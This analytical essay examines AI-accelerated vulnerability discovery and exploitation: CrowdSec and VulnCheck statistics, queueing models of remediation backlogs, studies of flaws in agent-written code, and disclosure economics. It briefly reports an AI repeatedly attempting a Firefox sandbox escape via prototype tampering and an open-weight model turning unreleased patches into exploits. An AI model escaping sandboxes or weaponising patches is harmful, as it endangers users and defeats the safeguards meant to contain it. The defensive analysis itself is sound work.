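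CrowdSec, which collects reports of attacks from 500,000 servers, has the strongest evidence of a surge. Among the new CVEs it tracks, the share exploited within 90 days of announcement rose from 8% in the last quarter of 2024 to 67% in the second quarter of 2026. The 90-day limit was the same for every quarter, so differences in follow-up time can't explain the rise. But CrowdSec decides which CVEs to track, and 67% corresponds to only 42 flaws. If its staff got better at picking flaws that attackers would want, or wrote detection rules sooner, the share would rise even if the attacks didn't change.

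### Flaws found with AI

Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities that Garrity tracked, or 1.3%. With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so the data do not firmly support the conclusion in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) that attackers exploit AI-found flaws at the same rate as others.

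The 1.3% and the comparison figure of 1.4% also measure different things, so they are close partly by coincidence. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in the half-year, including old flaws, divided by the number of CVEs published in that period. The 1.3% covers one particular set of flaws, many of them recent, and can only rise as attackers exploit more of them.

The 1.3% figure also doesn't measure how much attackers benefit from AI. The list includes only flaws whose finders publicly credited AI, and most of those finders report to the vendor first. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to say so, and if someone else later reports the same flaw, the catalogue will credit that person. The figure does suggest that large-scale searching by defenders has not yet given attackers many usable flaws. Attackers had used one of the 126 published CVEs that Garrity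 could trace to Anthropic's programme.

### What has sped up

Attacks in the first weeks after publication have probably become more common. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The share of exploited flaws attacked by publication day also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. Both can fall if more attacks now come soon after publication. Subtracting each share from 50% gives the proportion attacked between day 1 and the median. In 2025 this was 21.1%, or about 93 flaws per half-year, and in the first half of 2026 it was 26.6%, or about 131 flaws. Attackers therefore used at least 40% more flaws in a shorter period after publication.

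Some of this increase may come from better detection. CrowdSec became one of VulnCheck's sources in 2025 and was the first to report 64 of the 495 flaws in early 2026. But Google's analysts reached a similar conclusion from their own data. They attribute the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly building exploits for serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", and think AI may be helping attackers work backwards from patches. They give the BeyondTrust attacks as their example.

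Zero-days have not clearly increased. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's share of flaws exploited by publication day was 23.6% in 2024, so the first half of 2026 looks like a return to normal after a high 2025. The number of these flaws fell from about 128 per half-year in 2025 to 116 in the first half of 2026.

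AI's observable part in the change is still small. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, so AI probably explains little of the fall in its mean time to exploit up to then. Of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026, 8% described AI playing an operational part, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets. Some attackers may use AI without leaving a trace, so 8% is better read as a minimum.

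Attackers still heavily exploit old flaws, so installing new patches sooner leaves servers exposed if they still lack old ones. CrowdSec's 50 most exploited CVEs include some from 2002, 2012 and 2013, and 19 of the 50 date from 2021 or 2022. Attacks on a 2017 flaw in PHPUnit, a testing tool for programmers, came from 88,428 internet addresses.

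## When does a backlog of unfixed flaws keep growing?

Attackers can exploit an old flaw only until it is fixed, so the size of the backlog matters as well as the speed of attacks. The backlog on Anthropic's open-source dashboard tripled between May and November 2026. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can help distinguish a backlog that will eventually clear from one that will keep growing.

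### The pool and the queue

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, divides an organisation's flaws into two groups. The latent pool, *U*, holds the flaws that nobody has found, and the backlog, *B*, holds the known ones that nobody has fixed. Each month the pool changes by

*η* − *kλU* − *χ*.

Here *η* is the number of new flaws programmers introduce, *λ* is the share of the pool that people would find in a month without AI, and *k* is the acceleration factor. The last term, *χ*, covers flaws that disappear before anyone finds them, for example because a programmer deletes the faulty code. Many older models of vulnerability discovery leave out *η*, so their pool eventually empties. Such models suit a finished program better than one whose owner releases new code every week.

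Only a share *θ* of the findings are real and need fixing. They join the backlog at a monthly rate of

*a* = *θkλU*,

and the backlog changes each month by *a* minus the number of fixes. Maintainers can make at most *μ* fixes a month, which is their remediation capacity. The backlog starts to grow when *a* exceeds *μ*, and solving for *k* gives the critical acceleration factor:

*k*(critical) = *μ* / (*θλU*).

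This threshold holds only while the pool stays roughly the same size, and fast discovery shrinks the pool. For the long run, Faghani therefore uses a separate condition, that average arrivals must stay below average capacity. Suppose that *χ* is zero, so that somebody eventually finds every flaw. The pool then settles at the size where discovery matches introduction, *U* = *η*/(*kλ*). Putting this into the formula for arrivals gives

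*a* = *θη*,

from which *k* has cancelled out. However fast AI finds flaws, it can't go on finding more than programmers introduce.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical organisation, programmers introduce 500 flaws a month and the latent pool holds 10,000. Without AI, people find 5% of the pool each month, or 500 flaws, so its size stays level. Of those 500, 80% need fixing, or 400, and maintainers can fix 500 a month. The critical acceleration factor is therefore 500/400, or 1.25.

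Now AI raises *k* to 4. In the first month, arrivals jump to a rate of 1,600. After *t* months they are

*a*(*t*) = 400 + 1,200e^(−0.2*t*),

and, starting from nothing, the backlog is

*B*(*t*) = 6,000(1 − e^(−0.2*t*)) − 100*t*.

The backlog peaks near 4,260 after about 12 months and clears after about 60, by which time the pool has shrunk to 2,500. The last column of the table shows what happens if programmers introduce 700 flaws a month instead of 500 from the start.

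| Months after AI arrives | Latent pool | Arrivals per month | Backlog | Backlog with 700 new flaws a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4,760 | 760 | 3,590 | 3,990 |
| 12 | 3,180 | 510 | 4,260 | 5,450 |
| 24 | 2,560 | 410 | 3,550 | 6,600 |
| 36 | 2,510 | 400 | 2,400 | 7,360 |
| 60 | 2,500 | 400 | 0 | 8,800 |

With 700 new flaws a month, arrivals settle at 560 a month, 60 more than maintainers can fix, so the backlog never clears. It would also grow without AI, but later, because people would find flaws slowly at first and arrivals would take about 20 months to pass 500 a month. In this example, the backlog keeps growing if there are more than 625 new flaws a month, 25% above the starting rate.

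AI discovery therefore causes a temporary surge, but it leaves maintainers behind for five years. The length of the surge depends mostly on spare capacity. Draining the pool from 10,000 to 2,500 adds an extra 6,000 flaws that need fixing to the queue, and maintainers can spare only 100 fixes a month for them. If capacity rose by 20%, to 600 fixes a month, spare capacity would double and the backlog would clear in about 30 months. With more powerful AI (*k* = 10), the peak is higher, at about 6,280, but the backlog still clears after 72 months.

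A backlog can also grow while the total number of flaws in the software falls. The organisation starts with 8,000 known and unknown flaws that need fixing and ends with 2,000. The total falls by 100 every month, even in the year when the backlog is rising, because maintainers are now working at full capacity. Whether the organisation is safer in that year depends on how much more dangerous a flaw becomes once people know about it.

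The result that *k* has no long-run effect depends on setting *χ* to zero. If 1% of the pool instead disappears each month as programmers rewrite code, and 700 new flaws are added, long-run arrivals are 467 a month without AI and 533 with *k* = 4. The difference is flaws that AI finds before a rewrite would have removed them. Faster discovery alone can therefore make a stable queue unstable, but only when the number of flaws that institutions can fix each month falls in the narrow range between those two figures.

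All of this assumes that capacity limits how fast flaws are fixed. If each fix instead takes the same time however many flaws are waiting, the backlog settles at the arrival rate multiplied by that time. For example, 400 arrivals a month and a two-month delay give a steady backlog of 800. Qualys' records suggest that patch installation works roughly this way. The patching tracked by the open-source dashboard looks more limited by capacity, because it did not speed up as findings rose.

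### Does AI-written code add flaws faster?

If the rate of new flaws determines the backlog's long-run growth, it matters whether AI coding tools raise that rate. They could do so by putting more flaws in each line of code or by producing more lines. Several studies have compared flaws per line, mostly using static analysis, which scans code for risky patterns without running it.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Per line of source code, AI agents' contributions introduced 1.14 times as many security findings as human contributions, and 1.51 times as many high-severity findings. Later bug fixes also changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than human lines. Security fixes changed agents' lines at an estimated 20% higher rate, but the confidence interval ran from 18% lower to 75% higher.

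*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap among early-adopter developers who let a logging tool record their sessions with coding agents. "Vibe-coded" commits, in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, introduced about 3.8 times as many security findings per line as code that people wrote themselves. The share of vibe-coded sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% within eight months.

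*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in code written up to the end of 2025. The study matched AI-written code with older human code from the same projects and counted 10.04 alerts per thousand lines in the AI code and 13.56 in the human code. Many of those alerts concern harmless issues such as unused variables, and the rates of high-risk alerts were about equal, at 0.514 for AI and 0.52 for people. The study identified AI code from programmers' own comments, such as a note that ChatGPT wrote a function, so it mostly covers small pieces that somebody chose and checked, whereas agents now often write whole changes with less review.

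To see how much the disagreement matters, suppose agents write 75% of the invented organisation's new code, the share Google reports for itself, and the total amount of code stays the same. The last column treats each study's ratio of findings as a ratio of real flaws, which assumes static analysis measures real flaws more accurately than it does.

| Study and measure | Findings per line, AI relative to human | New flaws per month in the example |
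|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, all alerts | 0.74 | 400 |
| Mao and colleagues, high-risk alerts | 0.99 | 500 |
| Xia and Miller, all security findings | 1.14 | 550 |
| Xia and Miller, high severity | 1.51 | 690 |
| Baumann and colleagues, vibe-coded against human-only | 3.8 | 1,550 |

The tipping point of 625 is in the middle of this range, so the studies don't show whether the backlog would clear. The volume of code may matter more. Even if agents' code is as secure as people's, an organisation that produces 25% more code reaches the tipping point.

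Studies of ordinary bugs are more favourable to AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' and people's contributions generally caused bugs at similar rates, and that the agents' rate fell during the period studied. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at files where a person had fixed a bug and checked who had made the previous change. Each of three agents had made that change only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as its share of commits would predict. But this method ignores bugs that agents fix, and Xia and Miller found that agents make close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines.

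Few published vulnerabilities have been traced to AI-generated code so far. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that Georgia Tech researchers found 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. By 24 March, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78, out of 46,831 advisories scanned. That is under 0.2%, but changes made with an AI tool aren't always labelled as such, and flaws in recent code have had little time to surface. The monthly rise may just reflect wider use of the tools.

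Another experiment suggests that the rate of new flaws may depend on the number of unfixed ones, a link that Faghani's equations leave out. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a security-critical piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to rewrite it. They made two versions of each of 20 tasks, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across five models, the share of secure solutions averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

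The agents attributed their flawed solutions to following other code in 76.5% of cases when asked to explain them. When asked to review the same solutions, they spotted the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A warning not to copy bugs reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

In a second set of 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application alongside unrelated existing ones. When those applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure solutions fell by only 3.4 percentage points on average, and when they were secure, it rose by 4.4. The effect is therefore stronger when an agent has to rely on the existing code. Because secure code also improves results, an organisation would add new flaws faster when it is falling behind on fixes and more slowly when it is catching up.

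### Overloaded triage and shorter times to exploit

At the peak of the worked example, maintainers have 4,260 flaws waiting and fix 500 a month. If they took them in order of arrival, a newly reported flaw would wait eight and a half months. Good triage spares the worst flaws this wait by moving them to the front of the queue, but triage can be overloaded too.

Faghani defines triage load, *L*, as arrivals divided by the number that staff can assess. Up to a load of 1, triage quality, *Q*, is 1. Above that it falls:

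*Q* = 1 / (1 + *γ*(*L* − 1)),

where *γ* is the sensitivity to overload. If staff can assess 800 findings a month and 1,600 arrive, then *L* = 2, and with *γ* = 1 the quality is one half. Faghani divides the organisation's exposure by *Q*, so exposure doubles even if the backlog stays the same. The formula probably understates the problem, because it counts only findings that need fixing, whereas triage staff must also read the ones that turn out to be wrong. In the example, 1,600 findings that need fixing come with another 400 that don't.

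Attackers can use AI too. Faghani measures a flaw's exposure window as the time to fix it minus the time attackers need to build a reliable exploit, both counted from discovery. Suppose a fix takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20, which leaves a window of 10 days. If AI makes exploit writing four times as fast, the exploit is ready on day 5 and the window grows to 25 days. Even faster exploit writing could add at most 5 more days, because the window can't exceed the time to fix. At that point, nearly all further reduction in the window has to come from faster fixes.

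### What the simulation found

Faghani also simulated how a backlog could turn into a large break-in. The simulation has 260 connected computer systems and runs for 70 time steps, with *k* from 1 to 10. Unfixed flaws make a system easier to break into, and an attacker who controls one system can move to those connected to it. As *k* rose, the average backlog grew, and attackers compromised more systems by the end and took less time to compromise the first 20% of systems, weighted by importance.

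Faghani compared two defences at *k* = 8 in a network where a few hubs have many connections. One doubled the capacity to fix flaws. The other, segmentation, weakened the connections between systems by 60%, as a company might do by restricting which machines can communicate with each other.

| Defence | Average backlog per system | Risk (share of systems compromised, weighted by importance) | Largest cascade |
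|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Doubled fixing capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 | 0.587 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 0.548 |

In these results, doubling fixing capacity gave much lower risk and smaller cascades than segmentation did. Adding segmentation to doubled capacity lowered risk only from 0.657 to 0.623. The abstract emphasises the opposite, that segmentation can reduce the spread of an attack in such networks more than faster fixing does.

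This follows from the simulation's equations, in which a system's susceptibility to attack from its neighbours is 1 − e^(−0.55*B*). At the average backlogs in the table, susceptibility is about 38% with segmentation alone and 17% with doubled capacity. Doubling capacity therefore weakens the spread about as much as cutting the connections by 60%, and it also makes the initial break-in less likely, which segmentation does not.

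Neither ranking should influence real decisions much, because Faghani chose the parameters instead of measuring them. The chosen values heavily favour the attackers, who controlled 20% of the network, weighted by importance, after about 2.4 of the 70 steps, even with both defences in place. The model also never lets a system's chance of being compromised fall, so defenders can't recover a system they have lost. That probably makes segmentation look weaker than it is, since one of its purposes is to give defenders time to evict an intruder.

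### When attackers multiply

Faghani's equations don't track the number of attackers. Two related models include attacks directly, and they give different results for the case where AI speeds up both sides equally.

In the simpler model, from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), a vulnerability leaves the queue when somebody patches or exploits it. If AI quadruples the arrival rate of vulnerabilities, the attack rate and the patching rate, the backlog stays the same, but successful exploits also quadruple, from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If the patching rate stays the same while the other two quadruple, exploits rise to 13.23, more than six times the original rate.

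*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) combines the queue with a branching process, a model of a population whose members each produce more members. Here the population is the attackers working on one flaw. Each attacker draws in others, for instance by sharing a method, and leaves after exploiting the flaw. The number of attackers grows exponentially if they arrive faster than they leave. Meanwhile, defenders have to discover the flaw, which then waits its turn in the queue to be patched.

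The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the effective patching rate, which is patching capacity minus the arrival rate of new flaws. If the number of attackers grows exponentially at rate *g* and the chance that a flaw is still undiscovered falls exponentially at rate *d*, the expected number of attackers on undiscovered flaws changes as e^((*g* − *d*)*t*). When *g* is larger than *d*, a few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average is infinite. The same argument applies to patching.

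The table gives their example. The rows for faster defenders alone and for doubling every rate come from applying their formula to those cases.

| Case | Attacker growth | Discovery rate | Effective patching rate | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Defenders twice as fast | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.9 |
| AI doubles both sides' capabilities | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | unlimited |
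| Every rate in the model doubles | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

When AI doubles both sides' capabilities, patching becomes fast enough but discovery does not. This outcome depends on which rates Cosandal and colleagues hold fixed. In their model, AI doubles the rate at which attackers arrive, from 0.4 to 0.8, but attackers still leave at a rate of 0.25, so their growth rate more than triples. If AI also made attackers finish and leave twice as fast, and doubled the arrival rate of new flaws, the result would be the same 34 exploits per flaw in half the time. Forecasters therefore can't predict the effect of "equal acceleration" without specifying which rates accelerate.

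For a fixed defensive budget, the model's expected number of exploits is lowest when the discovery rate equals the effective patching rate. With a total of 0.7 to spend and new flaws arriving at 0.3, the best split is 0.2 for discovery and 0.5 for patching, since 0.3 of the patching only keeps pace with new flaws. This assumes that a unit of discovery costs as much as a unit of patching. If AI has made discovery much cheaper, the best plan would buy more discovery than this, and patching would be the slower of the two.

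The number of exploits can't grow without limit, because the number of vulnerable computers is finite. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers gradually lose interest, and the expected number of exploits in that version always stays finite. Both versions assume that attacks don't help defenders discover a flaw. In practice, defenders often learn of a flaw from a wave of break-ins, so one that thousands of attackers are using is unlikely to stay undiscovered for long.

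### Fitting the queue to real records

*Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) tested whether a queue model can estimate an organisation's capacity from only the dates when flaws entered and left the queue. One dataset, ARVO, covers more than 4,000 flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found in open-source programs. Fixing capacity in that dataset varied about ninefold between periods, although the estimated number of people at work stayed between 221 and 250. Assuming a constant capacity, such as the 500 a month in the worked example, is therefore a serious simplification.

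The fixing times were also heavy-tailed, with very long delays much more common than in the exponential distributions that simple queue models use. Yun and colleagues prove that such delays make a backlog's size depend on events far in the past. A surge of reports can therefore affect the backlog for much longer than the average fixing time suggests.

The other dataset contains security tickets from a large logistics company, which also kept records of its staff and output.

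| Period | Staff: company records | Staff: estimate | Tickets per day: company records | Tickets per day: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2019 | 119.7 | 129 | 33.1 | 33.7 |
| October 2019 to April 2020 | 106.0 | 107 | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| From April 2020 | 103.5 | 107 | 15.4 | 13.9 |

Etcibasi and colleagues report an accuracy of 91–96%. That is consistent with most of the table, but in the middle period the estimate of tickets per day was 39% too high. They also fit separate parameters to each period after the fact, so a good match doesn't show that their method can forecast the next period.

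They interpret the fall from about 33 tickets a day to 14 as a loss of capacity. A simpler explanation is that staff had fewer tickets to close. The company received around 200 a week before 2020 and around 100 afterwards, and closing 15.4 a day amounts to 108 a week, close to the number coming in. The closing rate measures capacity only when staff have more work than they can finish. In 2025 new detection tools pushed the number of tickets towards 500 a week, which would have been an excellent test of capacity, but the analysis stops before then.

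### Numbers that nobody has measured

Faghani suggests ways to estimate most of the parameters from an organisation's own records. For example, an organisation could estimate its capacity from how quickly it closes tickets, and the rate of new flaws from how often it releases software and how many defects turn up afterwards. But as the logistics company example shows, the rate of closing tickets measures capacity only for periods when staff were overloaded.

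The size of the latent pool is harder to estimate because nobody has found the flaws in it. Without that estimate, nobody can calculate the critical acceleration factor or say how large a surge will be. The long-run condition is easier to check because it needs only the rate of new flaws, the share that need fixing and the capacity to fix them. But the share that need fixing depends on who assesses the flaws, as curl's verdicts on its batch of AI reports showed.

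No one has measured how quickly triage gets worse under overload, how much a backlog helps an attacker spread, or how fast attackers recruit one another. Etcibasi and colleagues could not estimate the attack side of their queue because they had no data on exploitation.

Another gap is attackers' costs, which can change which defence works best. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2026) simulated defenders who either patched flaws known to be exploited first or followed a severity-based score. At one intermediate cost of developing an exploit, patching known exploited flaws first looked better by 3.0% of the baseline loss if attackers behaved as before. When attackers could adapt to the rule, following the score was better by 4.7%. Jiang and colleagues invented the costs because they had no data to calibrate them.

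## Does finding more flaws make software safer?

The case for hunting flaws assumes that software contains a limited number of flaws, so each fix leaves attackers fewer to find; that attackers would have found many of the same flaws anyway; and that users install the fixes before attackers can learn from them. If any of these assumptions is false, a search can leave users worse off than if nobody had looked. Josh Aas, whose non-profit group ISRG runs the web certificate service Let's Encrypt, writes in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that nobody knows yet whether attackers or defenders will gain more from language models.

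### Does the supply of flaws run out?

About two decades ago, Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that if fixing flaws leaves fewer to find, people should find fewer in any one version of a program as it ages. Data up to May 2003 showed no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Combining all 1,391 flaws gave a half-life of about 2.5 years. That was a best case, because new programs can't yet have old flaws, which makes depletion look faster than it is in the combined data. Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from attacks.

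Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) addressed the question with better data. It used the code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, to date each flaw. Of 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. But the decline was slow: half of the 87 took 2.6 years to be reported, and the true median time is longer because the 87 exclude flaws not yet found. One model estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end of the study, though it was the only one of seven that fitted the data acceptably.

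Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so fewer reports might just mean less searching. Programmers also keep adding new flaws. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011. Both programs became more secure, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

Firefox is now the best test of whether AI can find all of a program's security flaws. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Mozilla fixed 258 in all of 2025, then 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) divides April's total into 271 that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, 41 that outsiders reported and 111 others that Mozilla found itself, about a third of them without AI. In The Next Web's *Mozilla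 patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and says defenders can "finally find them all". Two weeks after announcing the 271 fixes, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet done so.

Later releases support the engineers. For Firefox 154, in August, Mozilla (2026) listed 58 entries. Four of these bundled several bugs, and more than 40 credited outsiders, about as many outside finds as in all of April. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 security fixes in a single release in late October. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla has stopped bundling the bugs it finds itself, so the October figure is roughly comparable with April's count of individual bugs but not with August's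 count of entries. Mozilla released five versions of Firefox in the ten weeks to late October, or one every two weeks, so 167 fixes is about 12 a day, compared with 14 a day in April.

That is far less depletion than the old estimates would predict. If Firefox's pool of flaws had a half-life of 2.5 years at the old pace, a search ten times as fast would halve it every three months. The rate of finds should then have fallen by about three quarters between April and October, but it fell by less than a fifth. One release is weak evidence, and Mozilla may have been searching harder by October.

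Better models probably explain part of it too. TecStudio credits all 167 fixes to OpenAI's tools, but this is doubtful. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Cyber model found 81 flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Still, those 81 were previously unknown, even after months of scanning with Anthropic's models. In practice, the flaws that matter are the ones current tools can find, and each new model adds to them. Curl, a much smaller program, seems closer to running out of such flaws, since its batch of 45 AI reports contained five vulnerabilities, all minor.

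The search also takes up engineers' time. Firefox's engineers now spend 27% of their effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Changing the design can take less work than fixing flaws one at a time. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier around code from websites, several times by tampering with shared templates called prototypes. Mozilla locked the prototypes instead of patching each route, and later saw in its logs that the AI had tried this kind of escape many times and failed.

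### Would attackers find the same flaws?

If the pool of undiscovered flaws were enormous and everyone searched it at random, two people would rarely find the same flaw, so fixing one would seldom deprive an attacker of anything. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research institute RAND, has the best data on this. It draws on records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and a quarter of them for more than 9.5 years.

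The true rate of rediscovery is probably higher. An average life of 6.9 years would imply about 13% a year if the rate were constant. No dataset includes the cases where a second attacker finds a flaw and keeps quiet. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment looked at 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited a finder between 2002 and 2004. For 14 of them, or 7.7%, two or three people had independently reported the flaw before the patch came out. Microsoft usually needed less than three months to write a patch, so at the same pace roughly a quarter of flaws would be rediscovered within a year.

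Ozment's first explanation was that people use similar tools, and AI makes this much more important. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which a defender finds 200 and an attacker finds 50. If both search at random, they will have about 10 in common, so fixing all 200 leaves the attacker with about 40. If both run the same model and it always finds the easiest flaws first, the defender's 200 will include all 50 of the attacker's, so fixing them leaves the attacker with none. But if the defender doesn't fix any of the 200, all 50 of the attacker's flaws still work.

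Real models fall in between. In NOVA's comparison of models on 14 projects, 21% of the flaws found by the most productive model were also found by at least one other model. For the least productive model, the share was 33%. That overlap, from a single round of scanning, is well above RAND's figure for a whole year. Two parties running the same model would presumably find more of the same flaws, though nobody has published a figure for attackers and defenders. Fixing flaws is therefore more useful than it was in 2017, and leaving known ones open is more dangerous.

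### What a published patch gives away

Anyone can compare a program before and after a patch to see which lines changed. If the new version checks the length of a message and the old one didn't, the old one probably mishandles long messages. Working out how to exploit the mistake used to take an expert days or weeks. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before the release that contains it, so attackers can study the fix before users can install it.

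Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download and run, turned Firefox fixes that were public but not yet released into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla has seen signs of the same ability, according to Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*. Mozilla can't hide the code itself, but it keeps reports of fixed flaws private until most users have updated. Since September it has also released new versions more often, which shortens the wait for fixes.

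Rescorla's model weighs this danger against the chance of rediscovery. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker will find the flaw if its discoverer stays silent. *C*(private) is the damage attackers do while only they know of it, and *C*(public) the damage after it becomes public. Disclosing the flaw costs *C*(public) for certain. Staying silent costs nothing if nobody else finds it, and both amounts if an attacker does. Disclosure is therefore better only if

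*p* × (*C*(private) + *C*(public)) > *C*(public).

If public attacks do ten times as much damage as secret ones, *p* has to exceed 91%. If quick patching makes the damage equal, *p* only has to exceed 50%. When attackers can easily build exploits from patches, *C*(public) rises and the case for keeping flaws secret gets stronger. Automatic updates weaken that case.

Rescorla also counts later damage as less bad than damage now, so staying silent can be better even if an attacker is certain to find the flaw eventually. If attackers take about four years on average to find it and the discount rate is 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if secret exploitation would add more than 12% to the total damage. Rescorla thought this unlikely, citing an estimate that attackers' secrets leak after about a month. But the flaws that Bilge and Dumitraş later studied had stayed secret for 312 days on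 average. And if AI makes attackers find flaws ten times as fast, the wait falls to about five months and the threshold to about 1%. By Rescorla's reasoning, staying silent is therefore harder to justify than it was, provided that users install the patch.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment in finding flaws first favours attackers and later defenders. As Murphy and Stone summarise the argument, an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws. If both sides search only a little, the defender will probably miss whatever the attacker finds, but if both search a lot, the defender will find nearly everything.

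A simple version of the model makes the turning point visible. A program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share *p* of them. The defender gets fixes installed in time for a share *f* of its own finds. The attacker then has

100 × *p* × (1 − *fp*)

usable flaws.

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if all fixes are installed | If 80% are | If 40% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
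| 30% | 21 | 23 | 26 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 70% | 21 | 31 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 60 |

If every fix is installed, the attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws, and does worse as search improves beyond that. If 80% of fixes are installed, the attacker's peak comes later and the defender's exposure never falls back to zero. If 50% or fewer are installed, every improvement in search helps the attacker. The defender's advantage weakens further when software keeps changing, because there are always more flaws to find.

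Many organisations belong in the right-hand column. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations", firms with old software, few security staff and slow patching. The UK survey they cite found slow updating, and also that only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained staff in security during the past year. Murphy and Stone object that the scaling argument depends on defenders spending more as the threat grows, which these firms mostly don't do.

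Murphy and Stone argue that such firms have escaped so far because there are more weak targets than skilled attackers. AI removes that limit. Catching up with today's best defenders would not be enough for a slow firm, because attackers will be faster by then too. The argument is persuasive about who will suffer most, but it is uncertain when the harm will come. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws rose only 10% in early 2026, but that count would miss a surge in which attackers used the same flaws against many more firms.

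### What is a head start worth?

Anthropic responded to the dangerous cases in the middle of that table by letting defenders search first. It launched Project Glasswing because it expected many companies to soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and it kept Mythos Preview from the public because no company had strong enough safeguards against misuse. Anthropic describes the months in which AI finds flaws quickly and people patch them slowly as a risky interim period. Early access is meant to let defenders get through part of that period before attackers have the same tools.

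How much this helps depends on how long the advantage lasts. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation, which is a reasonable guide to that length. The table below combines head starts of different lengths with Qualys' latest survival data on patch installation. It assumes that a defender finds the flaw on the first day and that installation begins when the patch comes out.

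| Head start | Machines still open if the patch takes 30 days | If the patch takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 100% |
| 4 months | 21% | about 34% |
| 7 months | 13% | about 18% |

These figures are optimistic for ordinary flaws, because Qualys tracked only flaws known to have been exploited. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, cites data from the testing company Veracode showing that security flaws have a half-life of 243 days. At that rate, a seven-month head start allows time to fix only 45% of them.

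Flaws that never get a patch matter more than either delay. At most 39% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May had a patch by November. If 40% of flaws get a patch, about two thirds of the affected machines are still vulnerable after seven months, and it makes almost no difference whether the patches took 30 days or 90. A longer head start would help much less than getting more patches written.

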